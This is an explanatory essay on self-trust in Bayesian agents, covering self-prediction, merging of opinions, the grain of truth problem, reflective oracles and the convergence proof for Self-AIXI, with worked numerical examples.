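# Self-trust in Bayesian agents: when an agent that predicts its own behaviour keeps relying on its future choices

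## What it means for an agent to predict and trust itself

A Bayesian agent is an idealised decision-maker that assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be, updates them by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. In most versions of the theory, those probabilities cover only the world outside the agent. In a smaller body of work, they also cover the agent's own behaviour. The agent is unsure what it will do later and treats its past actions as evidence. Self-trust, in this literature, means assigning a high probability to the hypothesis that one will keep choosing by one's current decision rule. The open questions are whether an agent keeps this trust as it gathers more evidence, and whether an agent that has it acts well.

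The usual starting point is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare AIXI to a man playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and never has to think about himself. An agent that lives inside its world, however, can try to predict its own next action, because that action is another fact about the world.

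### Histories, policies and values

At each step t, the agent takes an action a_t and the world returns a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a reward r_t. The history h is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 and so on. A policy π gives the probability π(a | h) of each next action a after any history h. An environment ν gives the probability ν(e | h, a) of each percept e after history h and action a. The probability of a whole history under a policy and an environment is the product of the action and percept probabilities along it.

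Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less. If each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.9, a reward ten steps away has about 35% of the weight of an immediate one. The value of a history, V(h), is the expected discounted reward after h under a given policy and environment. The action-value, Q(h, a), is the same quantity with the next action fixed as a.

An agent that does not know its environment gives a weight to each candidate and predicts with the weighted mixture, ψ. A self-predicting agent treats its own conduct the same way. Its self-model ζ is a mixture of policies,

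ζ(a | h) = Σ ω(π | h) · π(a | h),

where ω(π | h) is the current weight of policy π. Each action the agent takes multiplies the weight of every policy by π(a | h)/ζ(a | h), so policies that made the action likely gain at the expense of the rest. Self-AIXI, a design of 2023, keeps ψ and ζ as two separate beliefs. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, works instead with a single belief ξ over actions and percepts together.

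### Evidence from one's own actions

Suppose an agent considers two hypotheses about itself, "I always go left" and "I go left half the time", and starts with even odds between them. Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by the ratio of the probabilities of what happened under the two hypotheses. A left turn has probability 1 under the first hypothesis and 1/2 under the second, so each left turn doubles the odds in favour of the first. After five left turns the odds are 32 to 1, so the first hypothesis has probability 32/33, or about 97%, and the agent expects a sixth left turn with probability 65/66.

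We can measure evidence in bits by taking the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which it changes the odds. Each left turn here doubles the odds, so it provides one bit of evidence, and five left turns provide five bits. Bits are convenient for long histories because we can add them instead of multiplying the factors.

A single right turn would permanently rule out the first hypothesis, because "always" gave a right turn probability zero. If the hypothesis is instead "I go left 99% of the time", each left turn adds slightly under one bit of evidence for it and each right turn subtracts about 5.6. Five lefts then bring the odds to about 30 to 1, and one right turn afterwards lowers them to roughly 0.6 to 1, worse than at the start. When a hypothesis about one's own behaviour is sharp, a single wrong prediction can outweigh several correct ones.

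### Two ways of planning

A sequential planner optimises its whole future course. It asks which action is best now, on the assumption that it will take the best action at the next step, and the next, so its calculation contains a maximum at every step. A one-step planner takes a maximum only once, over its present action. For everything afterwards it averages over what it expects itself to do:

πS(h) = the action a that maximises Q_ξ(h, a).

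Here Q_ξ is the expected discounted reward under the belief ξ, given the history and the action a, and πS is the policy that results from choosing this way at every step.

A game in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) shows how a sequential planner differs from a one-step planner. A player can stop and collect 9, or go up. If he goes up and a second player also goes up, he gets a last move, where up gives him 10 and down gives him nothing. Suppose he is certain that the second player will go up. A sequential planner sees that up is best at the last move, assumes he will choose it, and so goes up now. A one-step planner must assign a probability p to going up at the last move if he goes up now. Going up now is worth 10p to him, so he stops and collects 9 unless p exceeds 0.9.

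The one-step planner looks worse in that game, since doubt about its later choices can make it lose a point it could have won. But a sequential planner ignores evidence about its own lapses. Even if it has failed to carry out its plan in the same situation a hundred times, it still assumes that it will follow the plan next time. Only an agent that treats its later actions as uncertain can foresee losing control of them, as a robot would need to do before entering a room where radiation scrambles its circuits. Wyeth regards this as a real trade-off, because an agent built to trust itself by planning sequentially would be unable to reason about anything that corrupts its actions.

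### Self-trust of degree 1−δ

For a one-step planner, then, everything depends on what it believes about its later self. Wyeth's condition can be written as an equation:

ξ = (1 − δ) · ψπS + δ · (remainder).

The term ψπS is the self-hypothesis, under which percepts come from the environment ψ and actions come from the agent's own rule πS. The remainder is a mixture of rival hypotheses. In some, the agent occasionally slips, acts at random, or something else takes control of its actions. In others, the environment is not ψ. An agent whose belief has this form has self-trust of degree 1−δ. Wyeth states this condition as an inequality, ξ ≥ (1−δ)·ψπS for every history, which makes the remainder (ξ − (1−δ)·ψπS)/δ.

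The agent assigns its self-hypothesis odds of 1−δ to δ. If δ is one in a thousand, the odds are 999 to 1, or nearly ten bits, so ten bits of contrary evidence would leave the agent at about even odds on whether it will go on being itself. Its trust is high but not dogmatic, and concerns how it will choose rather than how well its choices will turn out.

The definition is circular because πS is the optimal policy under ξ, and ξ includes πS, so neither can be defined before the other. Wyeth gets round this with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. He treats the oracle as a black box for most of his argument.

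Self-trust is easy to confuse with Bas van Fraassen's better-known reflection principle of 1984, which concerns trust in one's future beliefs rather than one's future choices. As Hájek (2016) puts it in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, the principle requires that one's present credence in a proposition equal the credence one expects to have in it at any later time. An agent that is sure it will update by Bayes' rule meets this requirement automatically, however little it trusts its future choices. In the example of the left turns, an agent that gives "always left" probability 1/2 expects a left with probability 3/4. A left would raise its credence in "always left" to 2/3, and a right would lower it to zero. Its expected later credence is therefore 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, the same as its present credence, so reflection holds even though the agent still gives a right turn probability 1/4.

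### Can a deliberating agent predict itself?

Some decision theorists deny that an agent can assign probabilities to its own acts. Isaac Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak and a strong version of this claim. On the weak thesis, an agent that is choosing does not give any of its options probability one or zero. On the strong thesis, it gives them no probabilities at all, so only this version is a problem for a self-model.

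Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, gave two arguments against assigning probabilities to acts, as two rival decision theories do. The first concerns betting. Ordinarily, the price a person will pay for a bet on an event, relative to the prize, reveals his probability for that event. But suppose the event is his own act, and a net gain above 4 would make that act his favourite. He should take a bet that costs 10 and pays 15, because he can then perform the act and gain 5. He should refuse one that costs 4 and pays 6, although the ratio of price to prize is the same. Since the ratio doesn't determine which bets he should take, he has no betting rate for the act and, Spohn concludes, no probability for it. The second argument is that the agent picks the act he likes best, however probable it was, and a model of the decision should not include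 a probability that plays no part in it.

Levi's *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) restates his different argument for the strong thesis. Suppose an agent prefers act a to act b and is offered a bet that he will do a. Since he can take the bet and do a, he should pay any price up to the full prize. His betting rate for a is therefore 1, and if betting rates are probabilities, he is certain that he will do a. But Levi also holds that an act is no longer available to an agent who is certain he won't do it. Only the best options would then be available, and a theory of rational choice would have no options to rule out. To avoid this, Levi does not assign the agent probabilities for the acts he is choosing between.

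Both betting arguments assume that an agent's probabilities match his betting rates, and this is their weakest premise. Rabinowicz grants that a deliberating agent has no stable betting rate for his present options, because the offer of the bet changes his motives. He concludes that probabilities and betting rates no longer match in such cases. Hájek is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but would be much less confident with a million dollars riding on it. He adds that a rational agent need not be certain of his own rationality, and that one can be sure of not ordering the white wine and still be able to order it. Levi does not concede, but his claim is more modest than his opponents sometimes make it. He says that such probabilities are useless in deliberation, not that they are incoherent. The matter remains unsettled. Vavova (2016), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, accepts some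 of Hájek's diagnoses but argues that he overlooked the most plausible version of the thesis and the best argument for it.

The objection that an agent has no use for probabilities of its own present actions is half right for a one-step planner. The planner ranks its options by Q_ξ(h, a), which is conditional on the action, so the action's probability drops out of the ranking, as Spohn says. But the agent needs that probability to learn from what it does, because, as Hájek points out, one cannot update by Bayes' rule on an event that had no probability beforehand. An agent that assigned no probability to its present act could not afterwards treat that act as evidence about what sort of agent it is, so it would learn nothing about itself from turning left five times.

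The objection applies mainly to the act now under deliberation, whereas self-trust concerns later acts. Levi allowed that an agent at the first stage of a decision can assign probabilities to what he will choose at the second, much as he would for another person's choices. By Rabinowicz's account, Spohn at first seemed inclined to extend the ban to future acts but had dropped the idea by 1999. Ledwig (2005), in *The No Probabilities for Acts-Principle*, likewise argues that the ban should be read as covering only acts the agent can perform now. Frederic Schick is an exception, at least for the weak thesis. Rabinowicz answers him with the game of 9 and 10, in which a player who may not form a view about his own last move cannot reason backwards from it.

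However, if a later act depends probabilistically on the present one, the later act's unconditional probability and its probabilities conditional on the present act together fix the probability of the present act. For example, the agent at even odds about its left turns gives its second turn a 3/4 probability of being left, which would become 5/6 after a first left and 1/2 after a first right. These three numbers are consistent only if the first turn also has a 3/4 probability of being left. An agent that learns about itself from its acts will always have this kind of dependence, so it cannot both follow the strong thesis and keep unconditional forecasts of its later acts. It can still plan with only the conditional probabilities, 5/6 and 1/2, which the strong thesis permits.

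Predicting its present action also creates a technical problem for the agent. To evaluate an action, the one-step planner conditions on taking it, and if the agent is certain it won't take that action, the formula divides by zero. Wyeth's belief ξ avoids this because it never gives a finite history probability zero. But an agent can still misjudge an action that it gives a small nonzero probability. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and could go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Conditional on going right, it therefore expects to be insane and to suffer the consequences, so it goes left. The calculation is correct, even though the right path may be perfectly good. Wyeth leaves open what happens to his own agent when learning drives the probability of some action very close to zero.

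## When a Bayesian learns to predict behaviour, including its own, 1962 to 2016

An agent that keeps going left, but starts at even odds between "I always go left" and "I go left half the time", soon predicts its turns almost perfectly. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the general theorem behind this in 1962, before any work on self-prediction, for two observers who have different beliefs and watch the same events. In 1993 two economists applied it to players learning each other's strategies. Applying it to an agent predicting its own behaviour is harder, because that behaviour depends on the predictions.

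### Merging of opinions

An observer sees an endless sequence of observations, such as coin flips or moves in a game. Q is the true probability distribution over such sequences, and P is the distribution the observer believes. Blackwell and Dubins assumed that P rules out nothing that Q allows, meaning that every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Mathematicians call this Q being absolutely continuous with respect to P. Blackwell and Dubins showed that under this condition, with probability one under Q, the largest gap between the observer's forecast and the true probability of any future event shrinks to zero as observations accumulate. This includes events that concern the whole infinite future. *Compatible Measures and Merging* describes this result as P merging to Q.

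An observer who gives the truth positive prior weight always meets the condition. Suppose P = w·Q + (1−w)·R, where Q is the true distribution, w is its prior weight, and R is any distribution. Then P gives every event at least w times its probability under Q, so P gives an event probability zero only if Q does too.

The proof in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online economics lecture, follows the ratio

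Z_n = Q(first n observations) / P(first n observations).

With weight w on the truth, this ratio never exceeds 1/w. Each new observation multiplies it by the ratio of the probabilities that Q and P gave to that observation. Under P, the ratio's expected value after the next observation equals its current value. This makes the ratio a non-negative martingale, so it converges with probability one, and under Q its limit is above zero. Once the ratio has nearly stopped changing, P and Q must give similar probabilities to what comes next, since any substantial difference would change the ratio again.

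The guarantee holds in only one direction. An observer who is evenly split between "always left" and "left half the time" will learn to predict a walker who always goes left. An observer who is certain of "always left" has no such guarantee if the walker flips a coin, because he gives any right turn probability zero.

Giving every finite history a positive probability is also not enough to make forecasts converge. If one observer is certain that a coin lands heads 50% of the time and another is certain of 60%, both consider any finite run of flips possible. But they disagree completely about the long-run share of heads, and no flips will change either one's mind, so d_n stays at its maximum of 1. Wyeth's belief ξ has well-defined updates because it gives every finite history a positive probability, but its forecasts need more than that to converge.

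Positive weight on the truth is sufficient for merging but not necessary. QuantEcon simulates two observers who spread their beliefs continuously over every possible bias of a coin, so neither gives any weight to the true bias of 65%. One initially expects heads 11% of the time and the other 89%. They still converge, though this follows from a different theorem. After 600 flips, their forecasts of the next flip differ by only about one percentage point, but d_n is still 0.23 because d_n also covers events in the distant future. An agent forecasting its next few actions therefore needs less than merging in the sense of Blackwell and Dubins.

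### A limit on the total loss

Merging happens at no fixed rate, but an observer who gives the truth positive prior weight also gets a bound that holds from the first step. If a mixture ζ gives prior weight w to the policy π that actually produces the actions, then ζ assigns any sequence of actions at least w times the probability that π assigns it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) states the same bound as a ratio of π's probability to ζ's that never exceeds 1/w.

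We can turn this into bits. Define the loss at one step as log2(π(a | h)/ζ(a | h)), which measures how much worse ζ predicted the action than π did. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the losses add up, and

total loss ≤ log2(1/w).

If w is 1/1024, the mixture ζ loses at most 10 bits to the true policy π in total. Suppose π is deterministic. The mixture loses at least one bit whenever it gives the coming action a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most ten times. It loses about 0.0145 bits when it gives the right action 99%, so it can give the right action 99% or less at most 689 times. When π is random, the loss at a single step can be negative, because ζ may give the chosen action a higher probability than π does, but the expected loss at each step is never negative and the bound on the total still holds.

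The bound limits the total loss but not when it occurs. Suppose an agent always goes left, and its self-model contains 1,024 equally weighted policies. One is "always left", and the others are "left until step k, then right", for every k from 1 to 1,023. The agent's first left turn rules out one policy and adds almost no loss, since the mixture gave that turn a probability of 1023/1024. The first 992 left turns together add five bits of loss, and the last 31 add another five. At step 1,023 only two policies remain, and after 1,022 left turns the agent gives itself an even chance of going right. It loses one more bit there and then predicts itself perfectly. A long record of correct self-prediction therefore does not rule out a poor forecast at the next step, although the bound limits how many poor forecasts there can be.

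### Players who learn each other's strategies

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, applied merging to people who play the same game forever. Each player knows his own payoffs and sees every past move, but he does not know the others' payoffs or strategies and need not assume that the others are rational. He begins with some belief about their strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule, and plays a best response to it. An earlier, two-player version of the paper contains the simplest form of their condition on these beliefs. The players' beliefs contain a grain of truth if "each assigns some positive probability to the strategy chosen by the opponent".

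Because of merging, the players' forecasts of future play become accurate. Players who respond optimally to accurate forecasts end up close to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could gain by changing only his own. They do not have to experiment on purpose.

The condition is hard to meet. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example where it is met. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3/4 if they cooperate and 1/4 if they defect. If only one defects, he gets 1 and the other gets 0. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some step t, or until someone defects, and then defect for ever. Once anyone has defected, each expects the other to keep defecting and so defects too. Before that, a player only has to decide when, if ever, to defect first. His best response is therefore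 a strategy of the same kind, so both players have a grain of truth. They end up either cooperating for ever or defecting for ever after some step.

This no longer holds once the class includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. A patient player can gain against tit-for-tat by returning to cooperation after a defection, and Leike and colleagues report that the best responses fall outside the enlarged class. A learner who plans well against every strategy in a class tends to need a strategy more complicated than any of them. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that still contains the best responses to beliefs over that class.

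Foster and Young (2001) gave reason to doubt that such a class existed. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* showed that in some very simple games with incomplete information, players almost never learn to predict each other even approximately. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show a side of a coin, and the first wins if the sides match, while the second wins if they differ. A rational player randomises only when both sides have exactly the same value to him. If a small random number, drawn from a continuous range, shifts the payoffs, exact ties have probability zero and both players act deterministically. Each player who had learned to predict the other would then exploit him, so they cannot both predict correctly and play rationally.

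### What an agent can learn about itself

Kalai and Lehrer's players are uncertain about one another, but each knows his own strategy. A self-predicting agent is also uncertain about its own policy πS and has to learn it. If its self-model ζ gives πS weight w, the bound of log2(1/w) bits applies to the agent's forecasts of its own actions, and those forecasts merge with its actual behaviour.

However, merging concerns only the future that follows the actual history. If two policies agree after every history on the agent's actual path, evidence from that path never changes the odds between them.

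Suppose, for example, that two policies in the self-model both go left at a fork 999 times in 1,000, but after a right turn one continues down the road and the other turns back. The agent favours the first at odds of 3 to 1. In fact the agent always goes left, and the odds stay at 3 to 1 however many times it does so. Turning right would not change them either, because both policies turn right equally often. The odds could change only once the agent acted after a right turn.

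The posterior therefore concentrates on policies that match the agent's behaviour on the path it takes, but it may never concentrate on the true policy alone. The proof of merging allows for this. The true policy's posterior weight after n steps is w·Z_n, and although Z_n must converge, w·Z_n need not converge to 1. If the true policy begins with weight 0.3 and a rival that differs from it only off this path begins with 0.1, the true policy's weight can never rise above 0.75.

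This would be harmless if the agent only wanted to forecast what it will do, but a one-step planner compares actions, so it also has to predict how it would behave after actions it will not take. Leike and colleagues use a theorem of Hutter's that has the same limitation. It shows that a Bayesian's estimate of the value of the policy it follows converges to the true value along the histories that this policy produces, but it gives no general guarantee for other policies. A grain of truth about itself therefore gives the agent good forecasts along the histories it encounters, while its forecasts elsewhere still depend on the prior.

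### The self-model has to contain something built from itself

So far we have assumed that ζ gives positive weight to πS. This assumption is circular, like Wyeth's definition of self-trust, because the self-model's class of policies must include πS, which depends on a mixture over the whole class.

A diagonal argument shows that no computer program can compute a mixture that gives positive weight to every policy a program could carry out. If one could, a second program could compute, at every step, how likely the mixture makes a left turn and a right turn, and then take the less likely of the two. (If it can only approximate these numbers, it can still pick an action whose probability is below 0.51, which is enough.) This second program is computable, so the mixture must give it some weight w, and the mixture's total loss on its actions cannot exceed log2(1/w) bits. But the mixture loses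 at least one bit at every step. With a weight of 1/1024, the total loss would exceed the 10-bit limit at step 11.

We could instead accept a mixture that no ordinary program can compute. But ordinary programs generally couldn't compute an agent that plans with such a mixture either, so the agent would fall outside the class it was supposed to belong to. If we enlarge the class to include the agent, we need a new mixture, and the same problem returns. An agent that simulated itself instead of using the mixture would also fail, because its simulation would have to simulate itself in turn, without end.

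Making a machine more powerful does not by itself enable it to predict its own behaviour. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that reveals whether any given ordinary program will ever stop. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out in *Reflective Oracles* that a machine with a halting oracle can predict ordinary programs but cannot, in general, predict another machine with the same oracle. An agent that models itself must be able to predict machines as powerful as itself.

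### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues found one by allowing the oracle to answer at random in exactly the cases where a definite answer would lead to contradiction. Their oracle takes a program M, which outputs 0 or 1, and a number p, and answers whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the probability equals p, the oracle may give either answer, with any probabilities. M may consult the oracle, even about M itself.

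Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong, because the program would never output 1 after a yes and would always output 1 after a no. If the oracle instead answers yes with probability x, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. When x is above one half, 1 − x is below one half, so the oracle has to answer no every time, which contradicts x. A value below one half fails in the same way. Only x = 1/2 works, because the program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the definition permits a random answer in that case.

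Fallenstein and colleagues proved that at least one oracle satisfies these conditions for all programs at once. They also gave a more elementary proof for suitable finite sets of questions, in which they build a game and take the oracle's answers from one of its Nash equilibria.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions without simulating anything. Suppose action 1 has an expected value of 0.8 and action 0 an expected value of 0.5. The agent asks the oracle whether a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.8 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.65 has a probability above one half of outputting 1. The oracle must answer yes, and the agent takes action 1. If the two values are equal, the program's probability is exactly one half and the oracle may answer at random. This does not lower the agent's expected reward, but the random choice can supply evidence against the agent's own policy. Two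 such agents playing matching pennies each show heads half the time, as in the Nash equilibrium, and the randomness comes from the oracle's answers.

The contrary program from the diagonal argument still exists, but it no longer makes prediction fail. It queries the oracle on whether the mixture gives a left turn more than a one-half chance, then does the opposite. Because it is an oracle program, it belongs to the class and has some weight in the mixture, say 1/1024, which limits the mixture's expected total loss to 10 bits. The mixture loses more than one bit whenever the oracle has to give a definite answer, so this can happen at fewer than ten steps on average. At every other step the mixture puts the chance of a left turn at exactly one half, the oracle may randomise, and the contrary program's action is itself random. No forecaster can predict such an action with certainty, and only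 the difference from the best possible forecast counts as loss.

### The grain of truth result of 2016

Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct a solution for agents that learn over time. They took the class of all environments that a program with a reflective oracle can produce. These environments may contain other agents, including Bayesian learners over the same class.

The first step was to show that a Bayesian mixture over the class also belongs to the class. Some programs never finish and so leave part of the probability unassigned, but the oracle assigns the missing part to one output or another. A program can then estimate any other program's probabilities by asking the oracle whether the probability is above 1/2, then, if so, whether it is above 3/4, and so on. This makes the mixture an oracle program too. The second step was to show that every environment in the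 class has an optimal policy that an oracle program can carry out. The agent compares the values of its actions by querying the oracle, much as in the example of 0.8 and 0.5. Since the mixture is in the class, an oracle program can also act optimally for the mixture. Each Bayesian agent can therefore give positive weight to a world that contains other agents of equal power.

The earlier impossibility results do not apply to the oracle class, for reasons that Wyeth and colleagues later explained. Foster and Young's argument requires payoffs disturbed by arbitrary real numbers, so that ties almost never occur. The oracle class does not allow such disturbances, and the oracle can influence the exact probabilities in the mixture enough to make two actions equal in value. John Nachbar's 1997 impossibility result assumes that for every random policy in the class, there is a deterministic one that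 always takes an action the random policy makes reasonably likely. This assumption fails for a policy in the oracle class that, at step t, queries the oracle about what the t-th program would do and does the opposite, so no deterministic program in the class can follow it at every step.

Leike and colleagues also showed that an ordinary program can approximate a reflective oracle. The program searches through partial sets of answers, checks them for contradictions over longer and longer runs, and backtracks when it finds one. Its answers converge to those of a true reflective oracle, though the program never has a known bound on its remaining error. A reflective oracle cannot serve as a halting oracle, because it sometimes answers at random and so its answers do not carry enough information to settle whether every program stops.

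But a grain of truth did not make every Bayesian agent act well. Kalai and Lehrer's players know the rules of their game, whereas Leike and colleagues considered agents that do not. In their example, two Bayesian agents play matching pennies without knowing it. Each initially believes that departing from a certain fixed course of play will very probably bring zero reward for ever. One keeps repeating a fixed sequence and the other always shows the same side. Both earn enough that deviating looks worse than continuing, so neither finds out that deviating is safe. They never reach an equilibrium, even though their forecasts of the actual play can be excellent throughout.

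Agents that use Thompson sampling converge to approximate equilibrium, even in unknown environments. Such an agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again. The randomness makes it try actions that a cautious Bayesian would never try. But these agents still do not generally learn what would happen after histories that never occur, and Leike and colleagues regard this as unavoidable when the environment is unknown.

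The 2016 paper also claimed somewhat more than it had proved. Its main theorem covers Thompson sampling in unknown games, while Kalai and Lehrer had asked about Bayesian players in a known game. According to Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, the earlier paper "did not fully correctly formulate or prove a solution" to the original problem. They supplied a proof by constructing the class of strategies explicitly and finding a mixture within it that gives every strategy positive weight. They later used the same construction for agents that predict themselves.

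These results all assume that every player consults the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for separate players, who have no obvious reason to share one. They consider the assumption sensible for a single agent that models both its world and itself.

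## Self-AIXI, an agent that learns its own policy instead of planning, 2023

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes Self-AIXI, an agent that learns to predict its own actions and uses those predictions instead of planning. Its main claim is that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI, which plans its whole future. Most of the proof is sound, but it depends on what the agent believes it would do after actions it never takes, and its experience provides little evidence about that.

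### AIXI as the standard of comparison

Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000. It gives every computable environment some prior weight, with more weight for simpler ones, and predicts percepts with the mixture ψ. It plans each action by searching through every possible course of later actions and percepts. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior, although AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but programs can approximate it.

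AIXI, which Catt and colleagues call the gold standard for acting in an unknown environment, sets a standard that depends on the choice of prior. Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that for any version of AIXI there is another universal prior under which it earns almost nothing while the best agent earns almost the maximum. Under some universal priors, even doing nothing is close to optimal. An agent that converges to AIXI therefore comes to perform as well as an AIXI with the same prior, and both perform badly if that prior is bad.

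### One maximum instead of many

Self-AIXI keeps the mixture ψ over environments and adds a self-model ζ, a separate mixture over policies. With γ as the discount factor, AIXI values an action a after history h by

Q∗(h, a) = Σ_e ψ(e | h, a) · [(1 − γ) · r + γ · max_a′ Q∗(hae, a′)],

and Self-AIXI values it by

Q^ζ(h, a) = Σ_e ψ(e | h, a) · [(1 − γ) · r + γ · Σ_a′ ζ(a′ | hae) · Q^ζ(hae, a′)].

The factor 1 − γ keeps values between 0 and 1. The two formulas differ only in the last term, where AIXI assumes that it will take the best next action and Self-AIXI averages over the actions it expects itself to take. Self-AIXI's policy πS picks the action with the highest Q^ζ(h, a), so it plans only one step ahead.

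In the second formula, ζ has already updated on the action a. Wyeth noticed that one equation in the 2023 paper instead weights the policies by what the agent believed before the action. Wyeth and colleagues think this was probably unintended, because it is inconsistent with the rest of the paper. They add that it would make Self-AIXI a kind of one-step causal decision theorist, an agent that ignores what its action reveals about itself.

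The difference can be large. Suppose the self-model is evenly split between "always left" and "always right", and the agent gets a reward of 1 if its next two turns match and 0 otherwise. Both policies produce matching turns, so behaving as predicted has an expected reward of 1. With updated weights, turning left also has an expected reward of 1, because a left turn rules out "always right". With the old weights, turning either way has an expected reward of only 1/2. The best single action would then look worse than behaving as predicted, and the first inequality in the convergence proof would fail.

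### Why replace search with a learned policy

Catt and colleagues wanted a theory of distillation, which people had justified mainly by its results, with little understanding of when it leads to optimal behaviour. Distillation stores the results of search so that a program does not have to start from nothing each time. For example, the game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero search ahead for good moves, train a neural network to predict the moves that the search found, and then use the network to guide later searches. A pure planner such as AIXI has to plan again after every observation and loses the work it did at the previous step. Self-AIXI is an extreme case of distillation, in which the learned policy replaces all of the search beyond the present action.

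A repeated task with two moves shows how this can work. At the first move, the agent can stop and collect a reward of 0.4, or continue. At the second, one option gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing. The self-model initially assigns each of these options a probability of one half, so continuing looks worth 0.5 and the agent continues. At the second move, it takes the better option. After several rounds, the self-model predicts that choice with high probability, and the estimated value of continuing approaches 1. AIXI would have valued continuing at 1 from the start, whereas Self-AIXI learns this value by observing its own choices. If stopping had given 0.6, Self-AIXI would have stopped every time and learned nothing about its second move.

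This approach also has a practical advantage, because an agent can estimate the value of its predicted behaviour by sampling possible futures from its two models, which is usually easier than estimating the value of optimal behaviour. Catt and colleagues hoped that strong sequence predictors, such as large language models, could eventually serve as both models.

### The convergence proof

The proof starts from the merging of opinions. If ζ gives πS positive weight, ζ's forecasts merge with the agent's behaviour along the histories that πS produces. Lemma 14 states that the expected value of the largest difference between the probabilities that ζ and πS, each combined with the same environment, give to any future event goes to zero.

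The next step uses three values, all with ψ as the environment. V^ζ(h) is the value of behaving as the self-model predicts. max_a Q^ζ(h, a) is the value of taking the best action now and then behaving as predicted. V^πS(h) is the value of what the agent will actually do, which is to take the action that looks best at every step. Catt and colleagues want to show that the gain from one greedy step, max_a Q^ζ(h, a) − V^ζ(h), shrinks to zero.

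To do this, they write that V^πS(h) equals max_a Q^ζ(h, a). This is generally false. In the two-move task, before the agent has learned anything, continuing and then behaving as predicted is worth 0.5, but πS will take the better second option and get 1. What does hold is an inequality. If the agent replaces its predicted action at the second step with the one that looks best, its expected reward cannot fall, and the same is true at the third step and every later one. Making all these replacements turns the middle value into V^πS(h), so V^πS(h) is at least as large. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, V^πS(h) and V^ζ(h) also differ by at most D. Together these facts give

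V^ζ(h) ≤ max_a Q^ζ(h, a) ≤ V^πS(h) ≤ V^ζ(h) + D.

The gain from one greedy step is therefore at most D. This bound is enough for the proof, which still holds if we replace the false equality with the inequality.

But a policy may still be far from optimal when changing one action would gain little, because a better plan might need two changes in a row. Lemma 15 bounds the shortfall Δ(h) = V∗(h) − V^π(h), the amount by which the value of a policy π is below the optimal value under ψ. The shortfall at h is at most the gain from one greedy step plus γ times the largest expected shortfall after any next action. We would like to apply the same bound to each later step, so that the discounting makes the total small, but the largest shortfall may follow an action the agent will not take.

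Lemma 15 therefore adds an assumption, that from some time onwards

E[max_a Σ_e ψ(e | h, a) · Δ(hae)] ≤ (1 + α) · E[Δ(hae)], with 1 + α < 1/γ.

The expectation E is over histories produced by the agent's policy, and a on the right-hand side is the action the agent takes. Catt and colleagues call a policy that meets this condition "sensible off-policy". For such a policy, if the expected gain from one greedy step stays below β, the expected shortfall is at most β/(1 − γ(1 + α)), which goes to zero as β does. With γ = 0.9, α = 0.05 and β = 0.001, the bound is about 0.018.

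Theorem 16 combines these steps to show that if πS is sensible off-policy, its expected shortfall goes to zero when the percepts come from the agent's own mixture ψ. Theorem 18, which the paper calls its main theorem, extends this to any true environment μ in the agent's class. Switching from ψ to μ multiplies the expected shortfall by at most 1/w(μ), where w(μ) is the prior weight of μ. For example, if that weight is a thousandth and the expected shortfall under ψ is a millionth, the expected shortfall under μ is at most a thousandth.

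The statement of Theorem 18 covers every μ in the class and omits the off-policy condition. But its proof consists only of Theorem 16 and the switch from ψ to μ, so it needs the condition too. The condition is also missing from the abstract's claim that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI.

### What the off-policy condition requires

The condition compares the shortfall one step after the agent's actual action with the largest shortfall that any action would leave at that step. The largest must be less than 1/γ times the actual one. It can be up to about 11% larger when γ = 0.9 and about 1% larger when γ = 0.99. The condition therefore becomes stricter as the agent becomes more patient.

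Suppose an agent can collect 0.5 at every step, or give up one step's reward to enter a second stage. In that stage, the right move earns 1 at every step from then on, and the wrong move earns nothing from then on. With γ = 0.9, staying is worth 0.5, while entering and then making the right move is worth 0.9. But the self-model predicts the wrong move, so the agent stays. The self-model can predict this even if it gives πS positive weight, because πS never enters, so after an entry only other policies affect its prediction. Its shortfall is about 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 after staying and about 1 after entering. This is a two-and-a-half-fold increase, far above the permitted 11%, so the condition fails, as it should, because this agent never becomes near-optimal.

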